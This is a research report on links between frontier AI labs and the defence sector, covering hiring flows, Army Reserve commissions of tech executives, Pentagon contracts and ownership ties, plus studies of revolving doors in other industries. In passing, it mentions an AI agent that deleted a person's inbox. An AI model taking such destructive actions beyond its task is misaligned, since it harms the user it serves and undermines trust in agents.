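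Northslope probably brings OpenAI Palantir's way of working with customers more than any military experience. OpenAI's way of working with customers may also come partly from Tomoro, the larger known source of engineers, which has worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. Axios does not report how many of Northslope's other engineers came from Palantir.

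These engineers have more power over safety than their rank suggests. They connect OpenAI's models to a customer's data, tools and business processes, so they may help decide whether a model can, for instance, send a payment before a person has checked it. A mistake there can do harm even if the lab tested the model thoroughly. OpenAI made the company a standalone unit so that it could develop its own "operating model, pace, and customer focus" while staying in close contact with the research and product teams. That separation might keep a sales-driven culture away from the people who train and test models, but it might equally let deployment engineers work too fast for the lab's safety staff to keep up.

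### Moves from labs to defence firms

Palmer Luckey, who had co-founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, left Facebook (now Meta) in 2017 and co-founded Anduril the same year. His move is weak evidence of what happens when a lab loses an AI researcher, because he built headsets and Facebook was not yet training general-purpose models.

Antoine Bordes is a closer fit. He helped run Meta's fundamental AI research lab, then went to Helsing to lead its AI work. There seems to be no press coverage of a comparable move from Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because people in classified work tend to publish little about themselves. The published figures on people leaving OpenAI are similarly inconclusive.

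Some people leave for firms with ties to the defence industry. Beiermeister moved from OpenAI to Founders Fund, where defence is one of the fields she invests in. The fund's partners include Peter Thiel, a founder of Palantir, and Trae Stephens, a founder of Anduril. A count of moves to defence-AI firms would miss hers, although she may now have more to do with such firms than she did at OpenAI.

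### Former officials, for comparison

Labs have hired far more people from government than they are known to have hired from defence-AI firms. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) counted 22 former Biden administration officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The Revolving Door Project is an advocacy group that wants to keep such people out of a future Democratic administration. Its count covers only senior officials from one presidency, so the total number of hires from government is almost certainly higher.

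The group lists current jobs for six of these people. Five work in government business or public policy, including Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, and Joel Meyer, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, who heads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. The sixth manages a child safety project at Meta. None of the six does AI research, which is roughly what one would expect, since few senior political appointees have the skills to train a model.

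OpenAI's most senior recruit from government is Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, who joined the board in June 2024 and can vote on how the company is run. The company also hired Dan Driscoll as senior counselor for national security modernization, two months after he resigned as Army secretary in September 2026. Gwanhoo Lee of American University sees Driscoll's appointment as part of a trend of hiring officials to strengthen OpenAI's government business (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). As far as anyone has reported, Driscoll's role is only advisory. He will advise OpenAI's leadership and help its teams understand what security institutions need (Rai, *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*).

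Intelligence and police veterans have taken security jobs at AI labs. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. Constantin (2026) relays these details from the Financial Times in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* and presents the hiring as a defence against foreign spies. Someone who monitors staff for leaks to a foreign government may also see leaks to a journalist, so this job can affect how safe employees feel about raising concerns outside the company.

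### Whether the moves cluster in certain jobs

The four people in the table who came to a lab with experience at Palantir or Anduril took different kinds of jobs. Stuckey went into security, Larson into government sales, McGrew into research and Beiermeister into product policy. These moves do not clearly show that people from defence-AI firms go mainly into government sales, security and deployment, where their experience is most useful, and rarely into research or safety. Including Northslope's founders would strengthen that pattern, but including the recruits from Scale AI would reverse it, because safety research would then be the largest category.

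Four people are too few to show whether these moves are concentrated in sales, security or deployment. If four out of five such moves were into those jobs, a random sample of four people would still include two or fewer who took them about 18% of the time. If only one in five were, a sample of the same size would include two or more just as often. Two out of four is therefore consistent with most moves being into those jobs, and also with few of them being so.

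The sample is not random either, and its bias probably hides some clustering. Larson has several public biographies because his job involves appearing before government audiences, and researchers often keep websites. A security engineer with a clearance, or a forward-deployed engineer working inside a bank, has little reason to publish anything. Fortune wrote about Yue mainly because an AI agent had deleted her inbox. News reports also miss moves that journalists are looking for. In August 2025, Business Insider used LinkedIn data to find at least ten DeepMind researchers whose moves to Meta no one had reported, although Meta's recruitment was already a major story.

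The list is also mostly about OpenAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI seem to have no widely reported executives from Palantir, Anduril or Helsing. They may have avoided hiring such people, or hired them into jobs that attract no coverage. Counting LinkedIn profiles by job could show which.

Such a count could still be a poor measure of influence if it treated every job alike. As head of research, McGrew could probably do more to help or hinder safety work at OpenAI than a hundred forward-deployed engineers.

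## Ties beyond hiring: ownership, shared contracts and military commissions

A lab can become closely connected to a defence firm without hiring anybody from it. Claude reached classified networks through an arrangement involving Palantir, and a merger made xAI part of SpaceX, a large defence contractor. A count of people changing jobs would include neither, so it is closer to a minimum than to a measure of the whole connection.

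Ties other than hiring matter because of what they let one side learn about the other (information) and what they let it decide (authority). The table ranks five of these ties from least to most authority. The last two columns are mostly inferences from the published terms of each arrangement.

| Tie | Example | Information it passes | Authority it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | Anthropic's national security council | What agencies want, and perhaps some of the lab's plans | None, unless a member also holds another post |
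| Joint product | Claude inside Palantir's platform | How the model performs and what customers ask of it | Control over access, for whichever partner holds the government's security approval |
| Engineers inside the customer | Anthropic's prototypes for the Pentagon | Daily detail of the customer's work, some of it secret | Many small design choices |
| Shared personnel | Detachment 201 | Whatever one person learns in both posts | Whatever that person can decide in either |
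| Common ownership | xAI and SpaceX | Anything the owner chooses to share | Budgets, appointments and releases |

The order would be different if it ranked ties only by how much people learn through them. An engineer who works beside a customer every day may learn far more than a shareholder. The authority that comes with ownership also varies a great deal, and a shareholder without voting rights may have less of it than an executive with two jobs.

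### Advisers

Anthropic announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. The eleven members it named include two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and two former heads of the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons (Anthropic, 2025). Another member, Patrick Shanahan, is a former acting defence secretary who was also on the board of the defence contractor Leidos. The council will help Anthropic find and develop national security uses for its models and support industry standards for responsible use. It will mostly advise on what to build, and the announcement gives it no power to approve or block anything.

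Fortune reported in October 2026 that one member, Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, was also a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects a majority of the company's board, so someone in both posts can hear what former defence officials recommend and then help choose the directors who decide whether to do it.

Still, having a council of well-connected advisers did not make Anthropic compliant. About six months after the council was created, the company was in open dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and President Trump banned the company in February 2026, according to El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (2026). The council's members may have argued privately for or against the company's refusal.

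Safety organisations form ties like these too. On 2 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The institute's first work will cover how to secure advanced models and how military users test them, according to the Center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The institute's director, Isaac Harris, served 23 years in the Navy and advised the defence secretary on China and technology security. Devin Kim, the Center's new president, was an engineer at Scale AI and then at xAI. A count of moves from defence-AI firms to labs would therefore include him, although he worked on trust and safety systems at Scale.

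A military tie alone is therefore poor evidence that an organisation cares little about safety. The Center for AI Safety presumably wants the Pentagon to use AI more carefully, and it would struggle to persuade officials without meeting them. The Center may also become slower to criticise officials whose cooperation its institute needs, but there is no evidence yet either way.

### Joint products and Pentagon contracts

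Government agencies generally can't put sensitive data on a system until it has security accreditation. A newcomer can take a long time to get accredited, but Palantir already was. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude within Palantir's platform, on Amazon's cloud. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* reports that the system was rated Impact Level 6, which allows it to hold data classified up to secret.

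In April 2025 Anthropic also joined FedStart, a Palantir programme that lets other companies run their products inside Palantir's accredited environment. This time the product was the ordinary Claude application, running on Google's cloud at Impact Level 5, one level lower than before. Palantir said the arrangement would let Anthropic offer Claude to millions of federal employees.

These arrangements gave Palantir considerable practical control. Anthropic wrote the usage policy, but Palantir ran the environment in which agencies used the model. Anthropic's knowledge of that use probably depended on what Palantir and its customers were willing and allowed to share. Palantir could also offer its customers other companies' models, but without Palantir, Anthropic would have needed another way to reach the same classified users.

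OpenAI's December 2024 partnership with Anduril on defence against drones is closer to combat, because a model's mistake could lead to a missed attack or a shot at the wrong aircraft. By mid-2025, Scale AI had offered the Pentagon Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model, and Meta had agreed with Anduril to pursue military contracts involving AI and augmented reality.

The agreements of spring 2026 gave several labs their own route onto classified networks, so they no longer needed a defence firm as an intermediary. This does not necessarily let a lab see more of how its technology is used there, because most of its safety staff probably lack the clearances to examine classified use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the companies and the Pentagon have published little about the terms, although OpenAI has said that its technology will not be used for domestic surveillance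 or autonomous weapons.

The legal form of many such deals also makes them hard to follow. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from the standard contracting regulations. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to production without another competition. According to the Bulletin, the Pentagon's use of these agreements rose from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, worth $18 billion that year. Frank Kendall, once the Pentagon's head of acquisition, encouraged their use in some cases but told the Bulletin that they carry a risk of corruption and of contracts too badly written to hold a supplier to account. The Bulletin also reports that the public database of government contracts does not show these agreements, so anyone who traces ties through contract records will miss some.

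The Bulletin also calculated that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for its work with nine AI firms in the last fiscal year. It found that the firms' spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, and that between 2022 and 2024 the firms and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%.

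These figures show growing commercial interest, but the sample is biased towards growth because the Bulletin chose firms that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a firm that had. The $5.8 billion is well under 1% of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion, and the five largest traditional contractors spend far more on politics. Still, even a small part of that budget gives a lab a reason to keep the military happy, whoever the lab employs.

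### Engineers inside the customer

A contract can put a lab's engineers in close contact with military users even if none of the engineers has worked for a defence firm. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was to run for two years. Anthropic said it would work directly with the Pentagon to find uses for its models, then build prototypes fine-tuned (given further training) on Pentagon data. The two sides would also exchange performance data and feedback from operations. The announcement does not specify where the engineers would work, but the work would be difficult to do remotely.

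This contact could be very useful for safety. An engineer who watches an analyst use a model may see it fail in ways that no test had covered. But if the failure happens in classified work, the engineer may be unable to describe it to the colleagues who could fix it. Engineers also learn what annoys the customer, which will include some safety precautions.

The Army has made similar plans to send software developers to operational units, including the 4th Infantry Division. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, has said that a group of part-time officers from technology companies helped with the planning, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). These officers are the best-documented example of people who work for technology companies and serve in the military at the same time.

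### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, who had already left OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, recruits senior executives as part-time advisers, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

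*Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that members serve at least 112 hours a year (about fourteen working days) and can work remotely. The pay is roughly $10,000 a year, which is trivial for people this rich, and rank and access are worth more. Career officers usually need 15 to 20 years to become lieutenant colonels, and many resented the executives' shortcut. Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, a Spanish air force colonel in the reserve, told El País that executives with a junior rank would have found it hard to talk directly to commanders.

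The conflict-of-interest rules looked weak at first. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four executives would not recuse themselves from their companies' business with the Pentagon. An Army spokesman responded that they would not make purchasing decisions. Nearly all of the roughly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides Military.com interviewed strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform but had concerns about how the Army had handled the launch.

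A year later the Army described much stricter rules. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that members must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests, file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and members may not help choose suppliers. Miller cited Sankar as an example, saying he could not deal with AI programmes as a reservist but had helped the Army manage talent.

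It is unclear how much the rules changed. The spokesperson cited the Pentagon's general ethics regulations, so some of these duties may have applied from the start without the Army explaining them. Both accounts could also be true, because an officer might take no part in Palantir's contracts while in uniform and still sell to the Army as a Palantir executive the next day. The financial disclosures are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them against the officers' tasks.

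Stan's article in The Next Web says Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, and that Palantir won an $823 million Army contract. A watchdog group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the military appointments broke federal conflict-of-interest rules. A letter quoted by MeriTalk warned that the officers might use non-public government information to benefit their employers.

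The Army's published account of the unit's work does not resolve these worries. The first four members advised on munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, autonomous systems and defence against drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). OpenAI had a partnership with Anduril on defence against drones when Weil, its product chief, joined the unit. The Army has not said which member worked on which subject, so Weil may not have advised on drone defence.

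All of these rules protect the Army's decisions rather than the lab's. The Army can stop Bosworth from advising it to buy Meta's products, but it has no reason to make him stand aside at Meta when the company decides what the military may do with its models. Only Meta could impose that rule. This gap matters more to a lab's safety culture than any other part of Detachment 201, because an executive who serves beside soldiers may find it harder to refuse military requests. He may also understand better how a model could get soldiers killed. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

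By late 2026 Weil had moved from OpenAI to Meta, according to the Bulletin, leaving two of the unit's original four members at Meta and none at OpenAI. His tie to the unit moved with him, whereas a contract would have stayed with OpenAI. In June 2026 three more executives joined: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research lab and later worked at Reddit. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary who swore them in, now advises OpenAI.

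The armed forces are extending the approach to more people. The Army plans to commission technologists as lieutenants and captains after as little as three to five years in the industry, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. The Navy has started an Innovation Unit that will match 15 reservists who already work at Silicon Valley organisations with 10 founders and chief executives from outside. About 300 people applied for those 10 places (Harper, 2026, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*). If these programmes grow, part-time service may become common among the engineers who build and test models, and a lab might not know which of its staff are reservists unless it asks.

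### Meta and Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Axios rounds the price up to $15 billion in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" work. Meta chose a minority stake to avoid the regulatory risks of a full takeover, according to a CNBC report cited by The Decoder (2025).

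Meta has a financial interest in nearly half of Scale, which sells to the Pentagon, but its shares carry no votes, so it cannot use them to appoint Scale's managers or decide which military contracts Scale takes. Meta might also learn about its rivals through Scale, whose customers included Google and OpenAI. The data they ordered could reveal what they were trying to teach their models, so they had reason to worry even if Scale never passed anything on.

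Wang's move probably transferred more authority than the ownership deal did. He had run a company with military customers and then took charge of AI work at a frontier lab, where he could decide whom to hire and what to prioritise. Several of Scale's safety researchers went to Meta the same summer. In this case the ownership deal and the hiring were parts of one transaction, so it makes little sense to ask which of them had an effect.

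Meta's interest in defence also came before the deal. Defense Llama already existed. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta and Scale shared an interest in defence technology and that Meta had announced its Anduril partnership the week before. Bosworth took his oath as an Army officer on the day newspapers reported the Scale purchase. Meta had evidently decided to work with the military by then, so Wang's arrival cannot explain that decision, although it may have affected what followed.

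### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's owners therefore received about a fifth of the combined company. xAI had bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025.

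SpaceX is a major defence contractor, though it does not fit the definition of a defence-AI firm because it began by launching rockets and makes much of its money from satellite internet. In 2025 it launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the Pentagon's national security launch programme. Its Starshield satellites can track targets and give early warning of missiles. About a fifth of its $18.7 billion revenue came from the US government, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That share includes civilian work for NASA, but it would have been higher if the total had excluded revenue from X and xAI.

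Full ownership gives the owner every kind of authority over a lab. SpaceX's managers can move engineers between rockets and Grok, set the safety team's budget and decide when a model is ready. In practice, Elon Musk can make these decisions alone. He was to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company's planned share offering, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the company intended to use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance requirements.

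The merger may have changed less than this suggests, because Musk already controlled both companies. He could already have told xAI to please the Pentagon, and xAI had signed its own Pentagon contract in July 2025. But the merger made the consequences of refusing a military request harder to separate. Before it, xAI would mainly have risked its own contract, whereas a refusal now might also put SpaceX's launches and satellites at risk. On the other hand, the Pentagon depends on SpaceX for nearly all of its larger launches and would find it hard to punish the company, so xAI could be in a better position to refuse than any other lab. Which of these matters more depends largely on what Musk wants. Whether xAI's safety practice changed after the merger is a separate question.

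The merger also connected SpaceX to Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). In about five days, that comes to $200 million, the most Anthropic could have earned from its two-year Pentagon agreement. The supply contract gives SpaceX no vote at Anthropic and is hard to place in the ranking of ties. But Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's terms, now relies on a defence contractor for some of its computing power, and losing that supply could disrupt its work more than losing the Pentagon's business did.

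## How newcomers change an organisation, and what other industries show

An engineer who has just arrived from Palantir can't order a lab to change how it tests a model, as an owner can, so any effect such engineers have on safety culture will usually be more gradual. They may bring skills the lab lacks, or habits it would be better without. Their arrival may affect who else applies to the lab and who leaves it. People at either kind of company may be lenient towards one they hope to join. The newcomers may also adopt the lab's culture more than they influence it.

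Nobody appears to have studied these effects in engineers who move between defence-AI firms and frontier labs. Studies of chip designers, credit analysts, lawyers and bank executives, whose work leaves better public records, have produced conflicting results.

### Skills

Patents make it unusually easy to follow skills from one employer to another because they list the earlier inventions they build on. When an inventor changes firms, researchers can check whether the new patents draw on the old employer's work. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, did this for 28 engineers who moved from American semiconductor firms to Korea or Taiwan. The engineers filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterwards, and the later patents cited inventions from the engineers' former employers more often than chance would explain.

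*Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), a companion paper by the same researchers, found that a hiring firm was more likely to gain knowledge this way if it was not too tied to its own established technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. A Palantir security engineer at a frontier lab fits the last two conditions quite well, but a Palantir engineer who joins the team that trains the models does not, because training is the lab's core work and its own people know it better.

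A firm that uses a recruit's ideas may have hired the person because it was already interested in those ideas. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) tested for this by matching each of 3,976 patents by inventors who later changed firms to a similar patent by an inventor who stayed. Before the moves, the hiring firms were already citing the future recruits' patents more than the matched ones. After allowing for that difference, they estimated that hiring an inventor roughly triples the firm's use of the inventor's earlier ideas. However, almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own work, and only about a third came from inventors who had not collaborated with the recruit. The recruits' share would have fallen over the years if colleagues had gradually picked up the ideas, but it did not fall much.

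If labs are similar, a security engineer from Palantir could greatly improve the systems they work on but teach the rest of the lab fairly little. The sign of a transferred skill would be a control or test that resembles one at the former employer and appears first in the newcomer's own team. If teams the newcomer never joined adopt it, or it stays in use after the newcomer leaves, the lab itself has learned something.

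### Habits

Patents don't record habits, so the evidence about them is mostly personal testimony. *Reflections on Palantir*, one of the fuller accounts, is an essay by a forward-deployed engineer who worked there for eight years from 2015. The engineer owns Palantir shares and worked mostly on healthcare and biology, so the essay is friendly to the company and has little detail about military projects.

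Palantir's forward-deployed engineers typically spent three or four days a week in the customer's offices and quickly wrote whatever code would solve the customer's problem, even if it was messy. Product engineers then turned the useful parts into reliable software that worked for many customers. Palantir could tolerate hasty code because the product engineers did this work. If a lab hires only forward-deployed engineers, their hasty code will stay as it is unless the lab's own engineers rework it.

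These engineers also learned to deal with gatekeepers. Departments that controlled a customer's data often resisted sharing it, and a pilot project of 8 to 12 weeks could be spent almost entirely on getting access. To succeed, engineers had to sense how people were reacting and win the trust of senior staff. A lab's safety team is also a gatekeeper, and an engineer with this experience might see it as one more department protecting its territory. But Palantir also realised that some of the resistance came from real security concerns, and it overcame those by building access controls and audit trails into the product. An engineer who took that lesson to a lab would try to address a safety team's objection rather than get around it.

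The essay gives little reason to expect Palantir veterans to defer to their bosses. Almost nobody at Palantir had a job title. One junior engineer argued heatedly with a director in an email thread copied to about a thousand colleagues, and the company admired engineers who ignored a director and built something that proved essential. Somebody used to this would probably speak up about a dangerous model, but they might also ignore a manager who told them to wait for the test results.

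On deference to customers, however, a Palantir veteran might bring nothing new to a frontier lab. The essay defends working for the military, spy agencies and immigration enforcement by arguing that it is better to be involved than to stay out. Its author concedes that this can become "a fully general argument for doing whatever the power structure wants" and says that each case needs its own judgement. By this account, during Donald Trump's first term Palantir stopped working with the deportation arm of the immigration service but continued working with its investigations arm. The essay applies the same reasoning to AI, and many people who work on safety at frontier labs justify their jobs in much the same way.

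If newcomers brought a habit from their previous employer, it would show up in the decisions they control. Their teams might ask for more exceptions to testing rules than similar teams in the same lab, or raise more objections. Comparing teams within one lab is better than comparing the lab with its own past, because competition can make every team hurry at once.

### Who applies and who leaves

An organisation's culture can change as people join and leave, even if nobody changes their mind. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that people are attracted to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations select people who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave, which he called attrition. Over time, this process makes the staff more alike.

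According to *Reflections on Palantir*, Palantir loudly supported the military when that was unfashionable in Silicon Valley, which attracted former soldiers and intelligence officers who mostly weren't joining Google. The company also told applicants to expect long hours, a lot of travel and pay below the market rate, and some job fairs threw it out for working with the government. People who joined anyway were unlikely to be put off by bad press.

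Small differences in who leaves can add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a lab's 1,000 staff would speak up about a rushed release. Each year a fifth of this group leaves, compared with a tenth of other staff, and only one in five replacements would speak up. After three years, about 215 of the 1,000 would speak up. This could happen without the lab hiring anyone from a defence firm, because news of a military contract might lead some people to leave and others to apply.

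An outsider could look for selection effects in resignations and applications, and ideally in repeated surveys of the same staff. Selection is the likely cause if individuals answer as they did before but the average has moved. If objectors started leaving before the defence hires arrived, the hires did not drive them out.

The people who move are also a selected group. An engineer who leaves Anduril for a lab's safety team has chosen to stop building weapons, and is probably not typical of Anduril's engineers. A newcomer's attitudes may therefore be the opposite of what critics infer from the culture of the newcomer's former firm.

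Comparing defence hires with a lab's other staff is also difficult because the others may have had their own contact with military priorities. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, read Pentagon calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023 and argue that even those for "basic research" steer academics towards military problems. Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main American centres of AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon. Someone who goes from there to a lab may be used to writing for a military reader without having worked at a defence firm. However, the study interprets what the Pentagon asked for and doesn't measure whether researchers changed.

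### Going easy on a future employer

The usual complaint about revolving doors is that people judge a company too leniently because they hope to work for it. At a lab, this could affect an employee who decides whether a defence firm's use of a model breaks the usage policy, or who tests a product the two companies built together. In government, it could affect an official who buys from OpenAI and would like to work there. The sign would be that the person treated their future employer more favourably than other companies, particularly in the last year or so before joining it.

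Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, provide a clean test because several agencies often rate the same borrower. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), compared the ratings of analysts who later joined a firm they rated with other agencies' ratings of that firm. Before switching jobs, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. The inflation averaged 0.18 to 0.23 of a notch, or step on the rating scale, according to a review of the research by Chicago Booth, a business school. This is like rating about one firm in five a step too high.

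The same review describes a study by Tabakovic and Wollmann of more than 10,000 American patent examiners, about 1,000 of whom left to work on patents in industry. Those who left had granted 10 to 16% more patents to the companies they went on to join. Examiners were also more generous to companies near their old universities, which Tabakovic and Wollmann took as a sign of where the examiners would like to live. Wollmann doubts that companies offer explicit deals and suspects that examiners learn to keep their careers in mind.

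*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) found almost the opposite. Kempf followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of complex securities between 2000 and 2009, and measured their accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct their ratings. A separate team made the corrections, so the analysts couldn't easily hide their mistakes. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average (roughly, in the top sixth) was 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. The analysts also became more accurate when their chances of such a job improved, so the prospect seems to have made them work harder.

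Kempf also found favouritism towards prospective employers. Analysts who were optimistic about a bank's deals were more likely to be hired by that bank, although general optimism did not improve their prospects. According to ProMarket, Kempf argues that this matters less than it seems because analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move. An analyst hoping for a job at a bank could therefore be more careful than colleagues on most work but more lenient on that bank's deals. Kempf concludes that banning analysts only from joining companies they have recently rated would reduce their effort less than a general ban would.

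Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also showed little sign of becoming lenient. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced 336 lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who left were no more lenient on average, and they won larger sums in cases with financial damages. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been especially tough, but some enforcement results were weaker among those based in Washington.

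The main limit of that study is that the SEC doesn't release data on suspects it investigated and chose not to charge, so a lawyer who dropped a case as a favour to a future employer would not appear. This matters a great deal for AI because the equivalent favour at a lab would be a test that nobody ran. An outsider who compared published test results would miss it, however strict the published tests were.

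The studies may disagree because some work is more visible to future employers. A law firm that has just lost to an SEC lawyer knows how good that lawyer is, and bankers could see which Moody's ratings held up, so being tough can help someone get hired. Few people outside a patent office would notice one generous decision among hundreds. Wollmann suggests instead that rating agencies can lose business if their work is poor, whereas a government office can't, but this does not fit the evidence on SEC lawyers. If visibility is what matters, labs have a problem, because much safety testing is confidential and testers can't easily use it to impress a future employer. Classified work would make this worse.

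### Newcomers who adapt, and hires that follow a decision

Most of these studies are about people leaving an organisation. For an engineer who joins a lab from Anduril, the likelier bias is towards the former employer, even without any hope of a job. The Chicago Booth review describes research on analysts who rated public bonds from the state where they grew up. Those who had moved away were more lenient than those who still lived there, and Kimberly Cornaggia, one of the researchers, thinks fond memories are the most likely reason. A former Anduril engineer might trust Anduril's safety claims for a similar reason.

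In the closest test of newcomers' behaviour, deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms, and found no systematic difference between the outcomes of their cases and those of other lawyers. The data covered only 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, too few to rule out a modest effect. The SEC may also have shaped these lawyers' behaviour by training them, supervising them and rewarding them for winning. Or the lawyers who applied may have been the ones who wanted to prosecute their old clients' friends.

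A lab could absorb engineers in the same way. Newcomers would then differ most from their colleagues in the first months, and less with time. A lab that already resembled the defence firm would have less to change in the engineers it hired from there. *Reflections on Palantir* names OpenAI and Anthropic as the main companies that now combine Palantir's intensity with its intellectual atmosphere.

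Newcomers sometimes appear to change an organisation that had already decided to change. Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) looked at financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after such a hire, the firm-specific part of share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level. The firms also borrowed less relative to their size, partly by paying smaller dividends. The effect was mostly stronger when the recruit came from an agency that monitors banks' risks rather than one that polices markets.

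Shive and Forster also looked at chief executives who gained regulatory experience because banks elected them to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. These executives' firms did not become less risky. This suggests that the firms that hired former regulators became safer because they had already decided to cut risk, perhaps under pressure from the regulator, and hired someone who knew how. The comparison isn't perfect, since part-time service on a board teaches less than years of examining banks.

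OpenAI may have hired Joseph Larson because it had already decided to sell more to the military, and a similar doubt applies when a hire is followed by an improvement. If a lab's security gets better after it hires Palantir's security chief, the lab may have decided to spend more on security before making the hire. The hire would appear first in the public record, so an observer could mistake it for the cause.

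### Former submariners and the nuclear industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission investigating the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own safety standards, and that December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to its own account, *our history*. INPO sends teams of experienced people to inspect nuclear plants and tells the owners what is wrong.

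INPO's first chief executive was Dennis Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had captained the first nuclear-powered submarine (Nuclear News' *Ann Winters* (2018)). Many others followed him from the Navy's reactor programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover had run for decades with famously strict standards. In a letter, Wilkinson's successor, Zack Pate, put the number at 65 by about 1990, when INPO had roughly 400 employees (Pate 2015). More than 20 of the 65 had commanded a nuclear submarine or cruiser. Navy veterans made up about a sixth of the staff but held nine of the top 11 executive posts.

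Pate credits them with much of the industry's recovery. He writes that in the 1970s American plants were among the worst performers in the two dozen or so countries with nuclear power, and that they are now among the best. Pate worked for Rickover and then ran INPO, so he has a stake in this account. Figures from the US Energy Information Administration confirm that performance improved but don't support his timing. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, so most of the gain came after INPO had been at work for a decade. Output measures reliability rather than safety, although badly run plants tend to do poorly on both. The government also tightened its rules after 1979, and INPO inspected every plant, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison.

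Still, the former submariners brought a discipline that suited the job. They had run reactors in a programme organised around preventing accidents, which the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia later cited as a model of independent safety authority. Power companies also ran reactors, so the submariners' skills transferred almost directly. INPO's purpose was to find fault with plants, and its inspectors had no reactor of their own to keep running on schedule.

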